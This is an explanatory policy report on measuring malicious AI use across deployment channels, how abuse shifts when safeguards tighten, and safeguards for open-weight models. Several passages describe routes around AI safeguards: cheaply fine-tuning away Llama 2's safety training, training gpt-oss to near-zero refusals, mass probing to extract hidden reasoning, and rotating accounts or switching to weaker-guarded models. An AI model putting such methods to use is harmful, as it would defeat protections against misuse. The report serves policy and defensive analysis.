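When a developer knows little about a user, the channel's base rate of malicious users is a sensible starting point. The developer can then adjust the odds as it learns more, as long as it doesn't count the same evidence twice. For example, a business channel may have only 1 malicious user in 18,000 because everyone in it has passed an identity check. A developer that cuts the odds another 18-fold for the same check would estimate 1 in 324,000 and be far too lenient.

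## How far rates of malicious use differ between channels

To set thresholds by channel, a developer needs to know what share of each channel's users are malicious. Anthropic and OpenAI publish quite a lot about the misuse they catch, but their regular transparency figures don't include that share for any channel.

### Bans and other published figures

In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. For the next six months, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, almost eight times as many. The table also includes the two earlier half-years, which Anthropic reported on in February (Anthropic, 2025) and August (Anthropic, 2025).

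| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals aren't base rates, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether 11.4 million is a large share of accounts, because the company doesn't publish the number of accounts alongside them. Anthropic was also growing very fast, which would raise the number of bans even if users behaved as before. It doesn't split the total by channel or by reason.

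Many of the bans may have nothing to do with dangerous use. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, so the total can include students in unsupported countries as well as ransomware gangs. The August 2025 report mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 reports list these other grounds too. Some of the increase could therefore come from counting more kinds of bans.

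One operator can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell Claude to AI labs in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell access. These services spread their traffic across the API and other companies' cloud platforms, and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

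Appeals don't show how many bans were mistakes. Only about 3.5% of the accounts banned in early 2026 led to an appeal, and someone with a disposable account has little reason to file one. A company can also correct mistakes without an appeal. Replying to a complaint by the user Madbaron (2026), *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed a mass suspension in mid-2026 that OpenAI had reported as resolved. According to Madbaron, OpenAI restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed, and a count of successful appeals would miss those.

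In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Its revenue for that period was $33.242 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026), so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

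That is a lot of money, but it doesn't show what share of users are malicious. One large reseller could account for more of it than thousands of scammers on free accounts, who bring in no money. The estimate includes customers who broke commercial terms and covers only those Anthropic had identified. Anthropic said the estimate might change as monitoring improved.

OpenAI's figures are harder to use. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports that the company made to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation, along with counts of government requests for data, but no total for banned accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which concerns moderation in the EU, lists ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and three other services, but not the API. It counts warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content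 can lead to several recorded actions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai.

OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2026. Dividing the 2025 moderation actions by that number would mix different services and periods.

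One OpenAI claim comes closer to what the threshold rule requires. OpenAI said people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If those were the only two uses, at least a quarter of scam-related use would be malicious. But OpenAI based this claim on internal signals, and the true share would be higher if it missed some scammers.

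Most other public information consists of individual cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covered an OpenAI report on bans of romance scammers, fake law firms and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Google and Microsoft have published similar reports. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, found that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the known use of Gemini by influence operations. That figure covers only known offenders, so it doesn't show how many of Gemini's users were offenders.

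### The 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the best public comparison between channels. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, and the study included only those with enough detail to match the users' actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

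Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly when one part was missing, for example when someone had built working malware but there was no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not the chance that an attack will succeed.

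About 80% of the 832 had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. There was no statistically significant difference in risk profile between people who had used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools. What users asked for was a better guide to risk. The 54 who used Claude for "lateral movement", moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

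If malicious API users were much more dangerous than malicious chat users, a developer would have a reason to set stricter thresholds for the API even if malicious users were equally common in both channels. The study provides no evidence of such a difference in danger. But everyone in it was malicious, so it can't show how common malicious users are in each channel.

The 80% figure can't show how far the rates differ either, because an outsider would also need to know how many honest people use Claude Code. To use two invented percentages, if 40% of all accounts use Claude Code, malicious users are six times as common among those accounts as among the rest. If 90% of all accounts use it, they are less than half as common.

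The way Guru and colleagues chose the accounts could also have raised the 80%. The study needed detailed records, and a coding agent probably leaves a more detailed record than a chat does because it runs commands and edits files. The comparison also doesn't cover every channel. A company's staff and a hobbyist may both use Claude Code, and the study has no separate results for business plans.

Better detection can also distort comparisons over time. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers started using Claude for riskier work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

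### Correcting for what the developer misses

One channel can have ten times the ban rate of another even if malicious accounts are equally common in both. Suppose a developer's consumer app and business channel each have 1,000 malicious accounts per million. If the developer catches half of them in the app and only 5% in the business channel, it will ban 500 accounts per million in the app and 50 per million in the business channel.

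The general formula is

malicious accounts per million = bans per million × share of bans that are correct / share of malicious accounts caught

If a tenth of the app's bans were mistakes, its rate would be 900 instead of 1,000.

This matters most in channels with little stored data, where the developer probably catches less misuse and may also be unsure how much it misses. If the developer could be catching anywhere from 2% to 10% of malicious accounts in the business channel, the same 50 bans mean between 500 and 2,500 malicious accounts per million. If it catches between 40% and 60% in the app, the range there is only about 830 to 1,250.

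Bans also depend on how willing a company is to punish its customers. Meta let some large advertisers collect hundreds of strikes for fraud, so a count of banned advertisers would have understated fraud in that group.

A developer can estimate its detection rate in each channel by opening accounts there, having staff imitate known attacks, and counting how many its systems catch. This is probably the simplest method, though real attackers may use tricks the staff haven't thought of.

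Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates a total from the overlap between two detectors. Suppose automated systems find 300 malicious accounts in a channel, investigators working separately find 200, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The automated systems caught 60 of the investigators' 200, or 30%. If they catch about 30% of all malicious accounts, the total is about 1,000. But this works only if the two detectors are independent. If both tend to find the same careless criminals, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 120 accounts on both lists, the estimate would be only 500, even if the true total were 1,000.

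### How payments, shops and platforms measure abuse

Card fraud is easier to count than AI misuse, and the EBA and ECB figures allow a rough comparison between channels. In 2024, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments and 0.033% of the value of all card payments, so the in-person rate must have been below 0.033%. Remote payments therefore had at least 2.8 times as much fraud per euro spent as in-person payments. If remote payments made up 30% of spending, a share chosen only for illustration, the in-person rate would be about 0.008% and the remote rate more than 11 times as high.

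Abuse rates can differ a lot between channels that offer the same service, but these rates were measured with safeguards in place. Shops check a card's chip and often a PIN, while online sellers use other checks, so the figures don't show how much fraud each channel would have with the same protection.

Shops have a harder problem, because someone who leaves without paying for an item doesn't report it. But shops can check a customer's basket against what the customer scanned. The criminologists Adrian Beck and Matt Hopkins did this in a 2016 study of scan-and-go shopping, in which customers scan items themselves as they walk around. In about a million audited trips, goods worth roughly 4% of sales had gone unscanned.

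The checkout technology company Grabango later used cameras in grocery stores and found that 6.7% of self-checkout transactions included at least one unpaid item, compared with about 0.3% at staffed tills. Grabango was selling an alternative to self-checkout, so it stood to gain from finding a large gap. But it applied the same test to both channels, and AI ban data lack a common test of this kind.

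Honest customers forget to scan items and barcodes fail, so a basket audit measures losses well but is a poor guide to intent. The choice of baskets also matters, because staff who check the people who look nervous will find more unpaid goods than an average basket contains and won't learn much about the customers they wave through.

Social media platforms avoid that problem by sampling at random. Facebook estimates the prevalence of hate speech by taking a random sample of post views and having reviewers label the posts. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube uses a similar method for all content that breaks its rules, and estimated 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views for the last quarter of that year. These samples include posts the platforms' filters missed, so the estimates don't depend on how good the filters are.

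A platform can remove far more fake accounts than remain in use. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts, but it estimated that about 5% of its 2.38 billion monthly users, or roughly 120 million, were fake. It had blocked most of the disabled accounts within minutes of registration, and a single automated attack often created many of them at once. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans could include many accounts of this kind.

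### What hit rates can show

A developer that can't sample at random might look at its hit rate, the share of reviewed accounts that turn out to be malicious. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) used hit rates from police searches to test whether officers were biased.

In their model, officers want to find as many drugs as possible, and searching a driver takes the same effort whatever the driver's race. If one group's hit rate is higher, officers search that group more. Drivers in that group then have more reason to leave their drugs at home, and the group's hit rate falls until it equals the other group's. An officer who is biased against a group will keep searching it even when its hit rate is lower. Under these assumptions, unequal hit rates are a sign of bias.

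The economists tested this on searches along Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. Police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers. They searched Black drivers far more often than their share of the traffic would suggest, but the similar hit rates were consistent with officers trying to maximise finds. The rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which suggested bias against them.

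Two channels can have equal hit rates even if they would have different amounts of misuse under equal monitoring. In this model, the rates become equal because police search one group more. A developer that found the same hit rate in its consumer app and its business channel might just be dividing its reviewers sensibly.

Outside the model, even the comparison of averages can go wrong. Suppose reviewers examine every account that seems to have at least a 10% chance of being malicious, and apply this rule equally in both channels. In each channel they review 1,000 accounts:

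| | Reviewed accounts with a 12% chance | Reviewed accounts with an 80% chance | Expected malicious accounts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 500 | 500 | 460 | 46% |
| Business channel | 900 | 100 | 188 | 18.8% |

Dropping the least suspicious reviews would lose the same 12% chance of finding misuse in either channel, so the business channel's hit rate, though less than half as high, doesn't show that the developer is wasting its reviewers' time there. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The average hit rate includes obvious cases that anyone would have reviewed, while the decision to review more or fewer accounts depends on the borderline ones.

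Hit rates also leave out accounts the developer didn't review. The hit rates in the table would be the same whether the two channels had 10,000 accounts or 10 million.

### What an AI developer would have to sample

A developer could estimate each channel's base rate of malicious use by reviewing a random sample of its accounts, whether or not a classifier had flagged them. This works well if misuse is fairly common. In a sample of 100,000 accounts from a channel where 1 in 1,000 is malicious, reviewers should find about 100, which is enough to put the rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per 1,000. If only 1 in 100,000 is malicious, they should expect to find one, and they have a 37% chance of finding none.

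Reviewers can estimate the share of requests that are malicious more efficiently by sampling flagged requests more heavily than unflagged ones, then weighting the results. Suppose a channel receives a million requests and a classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers check 1,000 of the flagged requests and find 200 malicious ones, so there are probably about 2,000 among the 10,000. They also check 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged requests and find one malicious one, which suggests about 99 among all the unflagged requests. The estimated share is about 0.21%, and the classifier catches about 95% of the malicious requests.

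The second estimate is very uncertain. Finding one malicious request in 10,000 is consistent with the classifier having missed anywhere from about 3 to 550, so it might catch only 78% of malicious requests. Reviewers' mistakes could distort the estimate even more. If they wrongly label 1 in 1,000 of the harmless unflagged requests as malicious, they will add about 990 to the estimate, so every apparent find among the unflagged requests needs a careful second review.

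Some requests, such as those for exploits, can't be classified as malicious or benign however carefully people read them. Reviewers should be able to mark these as undetermined. If they judge 0.1% of requests clearly malicious and can't decide on another 0.4%, the developer can report a range of 0.1% to 0.5%, since a single number would hide the uncertainty.

Sampling is still possible under zero data retention, but it is harder. A developer could run a more thorough automated review on a random sample of requests as they arrive, then keep only the counts. If customers keep their own logs, their staff could label a random sample and send the developer totals without any text. A customer may not want to admit that its employees misuse the model, so someone independent would need to check some of the labels.

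To make channels comparable, a developer would have to publish these things for each one:

- the number of active accounts and requests
- the sampling method and the number reviewed
- the estimated share that is malicious, separately for cybersecurity, biology and fraud, with the undetermined share
- the estimated detection rate and the safeguards in force at the time
- the number of separate operators behind the malicious accounts, as far as the developer can tell

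A comparison of misuse rates between channels should also report severity. The attacker behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 in the 832-account study, yet dozens of medium-risk users used about as many techniques. A simple count would give that attacker the same weight as a petty scammer.

Publishing detection rates by channel would also tell attackers where they are least likely to be caught. Developers could give the detailed figures to an independent auditor, as EU payment providers must do with their fraud calculations, and publish rounded or delayed versions. Even a rough public estimate would help settle whether different thresholds are worth the effort. For example, developers could report whether malicious exploit requests are twice or a hundred times as common in a consumer app as on a business plan.

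## Whether abuse moves when one channel is tightened

A developer with good estimates of misuse in every channel would still need to know how people respond when it changes a safeguard. Suppose it adds an identity check to its consumer app, and malicious requests there fall by half. Some of the people who sent them may have given up, while others may now be sending the same requests through an API account or to another company's model. The app's figures would be the same in either case.

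Criminologists call this movement *displacement*. A burglar who finds new locks on one street can try the next street, break into parked cars instead, or find another way into the same houses. For AI misuse, switching channels is a bit like trying the next street. Attackers can also switch providers or run a model on their own computers.

A control can also have the opposite effect and reduce crime in nearby places it doesn't cover, which is called *diffusion of benefits*. Thieves who hear about cameras in one car park may avoid the one next door too, because they don't know which one has them.

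### Locks, lighting and police patrols

The best-known count of both effects is Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks and lighting to make a crime harder or riskier to commit. They could check for displacement or diffusion in 102 evaluations, which supplied 574 observations. Crime had moved (displacement) in 26% of the observations, and the benefits had spread (diffusion) in 27%.

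These percentages are shares of observations, so they don't mean that 26% of the prevented crime went elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the results are meant as a general guide. The 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, so about half the evaluators hadn't looked for either effect.

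Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of police operations in small areas, found that crime also fell in most of the surrounding areas, although the reviewers couldn't test that result statistically. They concluded that the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there.

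One explanation is that a lot of crime depends on a convenient opportunity. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. If the owners install fences and better locks, many offenders will give up instead of looking for another target.

Evaluators have mostly looked for crime that moved to nearby places, which is probably the easiest kind of displacement to detect. A burglar who takes up online fraud disappears from the local crime figures. Similarly, an AI developer can't see what a banned user does on another company's service.

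Partial displacement still leaves fewer attacks overall. If a control removes 100 attacks from a channel and 30 reappear elsewhere, there are 70 fewer attacks. But the attacks that move might do more harm. Let *m* be the share that moves and *h* the harm of a moved attack relative to an original one. Total harm falls as long as *m* × *h* is less than 1. If *m* is 0.3, each moved attack would have to do about 3.3 times as much harm as before to cancel the gain.

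### Chip cards in Britain

Card fraud is a harder test, because a thief with stolen card details can often use them in more than one way. In October 2003, British banks began rolling out chip and PIN, which made it much harder to use a cloned card in a shop. It did not protect remote payments, where the buyer types a card number into a website or reads it over the phone.

In British shops, chip and PIN worked. Counterfeit fraud on domestic in-store payments fell from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million a few years later, according to American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*. But remote fraud grew, and so, for a while, did losses on cloned British cards used anywhere in the world:

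| Year | Remote card fraud | Counterfeit cards, including use abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £150.8 million | £129.7 million |
| 2005 | £183.2 million | About £97 million |
| 2008 | £328.4 million | £169.8 million |
| 2009 | £266.4 million | £80.9 million |

The early figures are in Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost 504 million in UK* and *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*. APACS was the main body for the UK payments industry.

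Remote fraud grew by 24% in 2004, when the rollout of chip and PIN was still at an early stage, and by an average of 21% a year over the next four years. Many observers blamed chip and PIN for the later growth, which more than doubled remote fraud between 2004 and 2008. But if large numbers of criminals had switched from shops to websites, one might expect the growth to have sped up.

People were also buying far more online. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* compares a 243% rise in remote fraud between 2001 and 2008 with a 524% rise in online shopping, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. If remote fraud had kept pace with online shopping, it would have reached about £600 million in 2008, so on this comparison the growth in shopping is more than enough to explain the entire increase in fraud.

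The comparison overstates how much of the rise in fraud the growth in spending could explain, because remote fraud includes phone and mail orders and the shopping figure doesn't. If people had spent a steady £20 billion a year on those orders, an amount chosen only for illustration, total remote spending would have risen by 130%, much less than the fraud did. Assuming phone and mail orders were steady, the growth in spending could explain the whole rise only if those orders came to less than about £7.6 billion a year. According to IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*, APACS itself cited both the growing number of people shopping online and criminals' search for alternatives to chip and PIN.

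The evidence for displacement to other countries is much better. Criminals copied the magnetic stripe that British cards still had and used the clones in countries that hadn't adopted chips. By 2008, counterfeit losses were 31% higher than in 2004, and APACS attributed the vast majority to this kind of fraud, according to Electronic Payments International. Fraud abroad then fell by 47% in 2009, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets*, although the industry's association saw no single cause for that year's fall in card fraud.

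Professional Security reported that total card fraud fell from 0.141% of spending in 2004 to 0.095% in 2006. By 2008 it had risen to 0.12%, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, so about half of the improvement had been lost.

Remote fraud finally fell in 2009, by 19%. Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK* attributes this partly to retailers and banks using more fraud detection, and to more customers confirming their identity online. So fraud in the second channel fell once that channel had better safeguards of its own.

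### Chip cards in the United States

The US adopted chips about a decade later, and Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, measured both kinds of fraud over a year of rapid change. The remote fraud rate for 2015 in this table follows from their other figures:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending that used chips | 3.2% | 26.4% |
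| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud rate | 0.122% | 0.093% |
| Remote fraud rate | About 0.154% | 0.187% |
| Fraud rate for all card payments | 0.136% | 0.135% |

Remote spending grew by about 11%, which at the 2015 fraud rate would have added about $0.37 billion of remote fraud, or roughly a third of the actual increase. The remaining $0.8 billion nearly equals the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud, so *m* × *h*, in the notation above, was close to 1.

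This match doesn't prove that the same criminals moved. Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud* also mentions the aftereffects of data breaches, which would raise remote fraud whatever happened in shops. Card fraud rates had been rising before 2015, so a steady overall rate may have been an improvement. Still, the US figures are the strongest evidence here that tightening one channel can bring almost no net reduction in the first year.

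### Communities that left Reddit

On the discussion site Reddit, volunteers run communities on particular topics. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves "involuntary celibates", in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a large pro-Trump community, from posting. Leaders of both groups set up independent websites and urged members to move there.

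*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of what happened next. It uses more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move to estimate how much activity changed at the time of the move. The table gives each change as a percentage of the average before the move.

| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
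| Daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Daily active users | −65% | −116% |
| Daily newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |
| Toxic share of posts that mention the group's usual targets | +42% | No significant change |

The Incels community had been growing on Reddit, and the model compares the new site with the level the community would have reached if that growth had continued, so the estimated fall can be larger than the earlier average.

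Posts per user rose on the new sites because the casual members had stayed behind, not because the bans had made members more committed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched people who used the same name on both sites. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after moving, typically about 43% less for The_Donald and 31% less for Incels.

After the move, the most active quarter of matched users posted about a quarter as much as before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues see this as evidence that the move hadn't made a dedicated core of users more active. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for being unusually active in one period tend to be less active afterwards.

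The_Donald did become more toxic. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the toxic share rose from roughly 2% to 3%. But the total number of posts fell by 55%, so there would have been about a third fewer toxic posts if members had mentioned those targets as often as before. They mentioned them less often, so the fall was probably larger. Post counts don't measure whether a smaller, angrier group does more harm offline.

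These communities were well placed to move because their leaders wanted to go, had discussed it in advance, and could direct everyone to one new address. Most of the activity still disappeared, perhaps because a forum loses much of its appeal when its audience doesn't follow. Scammers don't have this problem, since they don't need other scammers to move with them.

### AI users who move or come back

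Anthropic described several kinds of movement in its September 2026 threat report. In the largest case, it accused the Chinese company Alibaba of covertly using nearly 5,000 fraudulent Claude accounts to train its own model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which had also carried requests from two other Chinese companies. Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

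Three US security agencies made a broader accusation the same week, calling such copying by Chinese AI companies "systematic", according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing has rejected the US claims.

Bans did little here because accounts are cheap compared with what they provide. At a hypothetical price of $20 per account, replacing 5,000 accounts ten times would cost $1 million, or less than one cent for each of the 151 million exchanges.

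Another Chinese company, Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model. Anthropic says they did so expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is the best public example of AI users choosing between models in the way assumed in the attacker-choice model.

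Anthropic's stricter safeguards protected Fable, but some of the activity moved to another Anthropic model with weaker safeguards, and the rest moved to a competitor's model. Zhipu mainly used Opus to grade the competitor's answers.

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos. This is only weak evidence that strong safeguards push people towards other models, because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable didn't launch until June.

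People running scams and propaganda campaigns often use several providers from the start. One network of fake dating apps used Claude for its automated conversations, a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes threat actors using different models at different stages of their work. Someone who already has accounts with three companies can quickly replace one of them, although these cases aren't displacement because nobody had blocked the users.

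Some banned users return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned them and expected him to try again.

A refusal can also fail to stop a project. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, but with very little success. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each. It is unclear from this case whether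 ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

People who are refused sometimes settle for something milder. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security services would act against them. When Claude refused, he switched to stories based on anonymous sources, which is displacement with an *h* well below 1.

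Other people keep using the same channel even when an alternative is available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT although they could have run Chinese open-weight models without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI couldn't determine why. The operators may have thought ChatGPT wrote more natural English, in which case the Chinese models weren't perfect substitutes for it.

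A ban may also come too late to stop the abuse. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models. Banning the consultant stopped further development work with Claude, but the system kept running.

### How many people stop

These cases can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and persistent people are more likely to end up in such a report. The cases also leave out users who give up after a ban and users who return unnoticed.

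A developer could roughly estimate how many banned users return. Suppose it bans 1,000 people and links 150 of them to new accounts within three months. If tests with staff accounts suggest that it recognises 60% of returning users, about 250 came back. The other 750 either stopped or went to another company, and only that company could tell which.

AI companies already share some of the information they would need to tell whether abuse moves between their platforms. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, which helped Anthropic find and remove a political influence campaign in Kenya. The tip worked a little like diffusion of benefits, because one company's investigation protected another company's model. The companies could also count the cases where a tip from one leads another to find abuse, and publish the total.

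A developer could also introduce safeguards in stages, tightening the safeguards on its consumer app in a few countries first to see whether similar requests from those countries increased in its other channels. Criminologists do much the same when they compare the streets around a new camera with streets further away.

### What makes it easy to move

The cases differ in how good the alternatives were and who helped people reach them:

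| | Closest alternative | Cost of moving | Reward | Organised help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks and lighting | Another street or building, often less convenient | Moderate | Usually small | Rare | Displacement in 26% of observations |
| Chip cards | The same card details, online or abroad | Low | High | A trade in stolen card data | Large shift abroad from Britain; little net reduction in the US at first |
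| Reddit communities | A new website with a smaller audience | Low | Mostly social | Moderators planned the move | Posts fell by 55% and 73% |
| AI distillation | More accounts, or a rival's model | Low | Very high | Services that sell access | Traffic moved quickly |

An AI company's channels are very close substitutes because they often provide the same model, and the main obstacle to switching is getting access. None of the AI cases above shows anyone moving to a business account because a consumer app had become stricter. Some hackers did switch to API keys stolen from businesses, but the keys also gave them free computing and hid their identity, which were reasons to switch whatever the safeguards.

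Casual misuse is probably the kind of misuse most like ordinary crime. Someone who asks a chat app for something harmful out of anger or curiosity is unlikely to set up a company to get an answer. But trying another free app takes a minute, much less effort than finding another building to burgle, so more of these people may switch providers than the crime reviews suggest.

Scams and influence campaigns are more like card fraud. An average model can write a convincing message, and other things often matter more than the quality of the text. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single ChatGPT prompt. One had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, and the main difference seemed to be the accounts' follower counts. Losing access to the best model would hinder this work very little. Stricter safeguards in one channel would mostly move the activity elsewhere, unless other providers and the social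 networks also acted.

For distillation, the sellers are a better target than individual accounts. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group. It can also require identity checks, which make each replacement account more expensive. Since several companies sometimes share one seller, removing that seller could disrupt all of them.

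Tightening security in one place sometimes reduces crime nearby too, perhaps partly because offenders are unsure which places are protected. Developers can't rely much on that uncertainty, because attackers can test an AI system's safeguards far more times than a car thief can test car parks. One lab that was trying to extract Claude's hidden reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which methods worked, then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

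Skilled hackers are somewhere in between. They can get useful help from many models, but some care a lot about having the best one. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed. If such a hacker has to use a weaker model, the attacks may continue with less success, so the safeguard has still done some good.

None of these cases is a good guide to biological weapons, because so few people attempt them that a displacement rate would mean little. The potential harm is so great that a common minimum of safeguards in every channel is justified even if almost everyone a developer blocks gives up.

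## Setting safeguards for open-weight models

A minimum set of safeguards for all deployment channels is hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because the developer can't ban users, read logs or change a classifier threshold after the weights are downloaded. Even refusals trained into the model are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing.

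The developer therefore makes one decision that covers every later user. Under the threshold rule, publishing the weights is like agreeing in advance to answer every request anyone will ever send. The developer can still choose which abilities the model has, whether to publish it, and when.

### Testing the worst version of a model

Many release tests measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but this is of little use for open-weight models because anyone can remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch.

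They first trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some that required finding errors another model had planted in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

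In biology, the modification made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the modified version beat the human experts' score. The modified version was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. A model at that level gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average across four tests by the non-profit SecureBio.

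The cybersecurity training barely helped. The modified model scored below o3 and, without hints, couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered two questions in deciding whether to publish. It asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's threshold for High capability, and concluded that they couldn't. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

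The study could have missed some of the danger because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. But Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of rival open models, because they didn't give those models the same malicious training.

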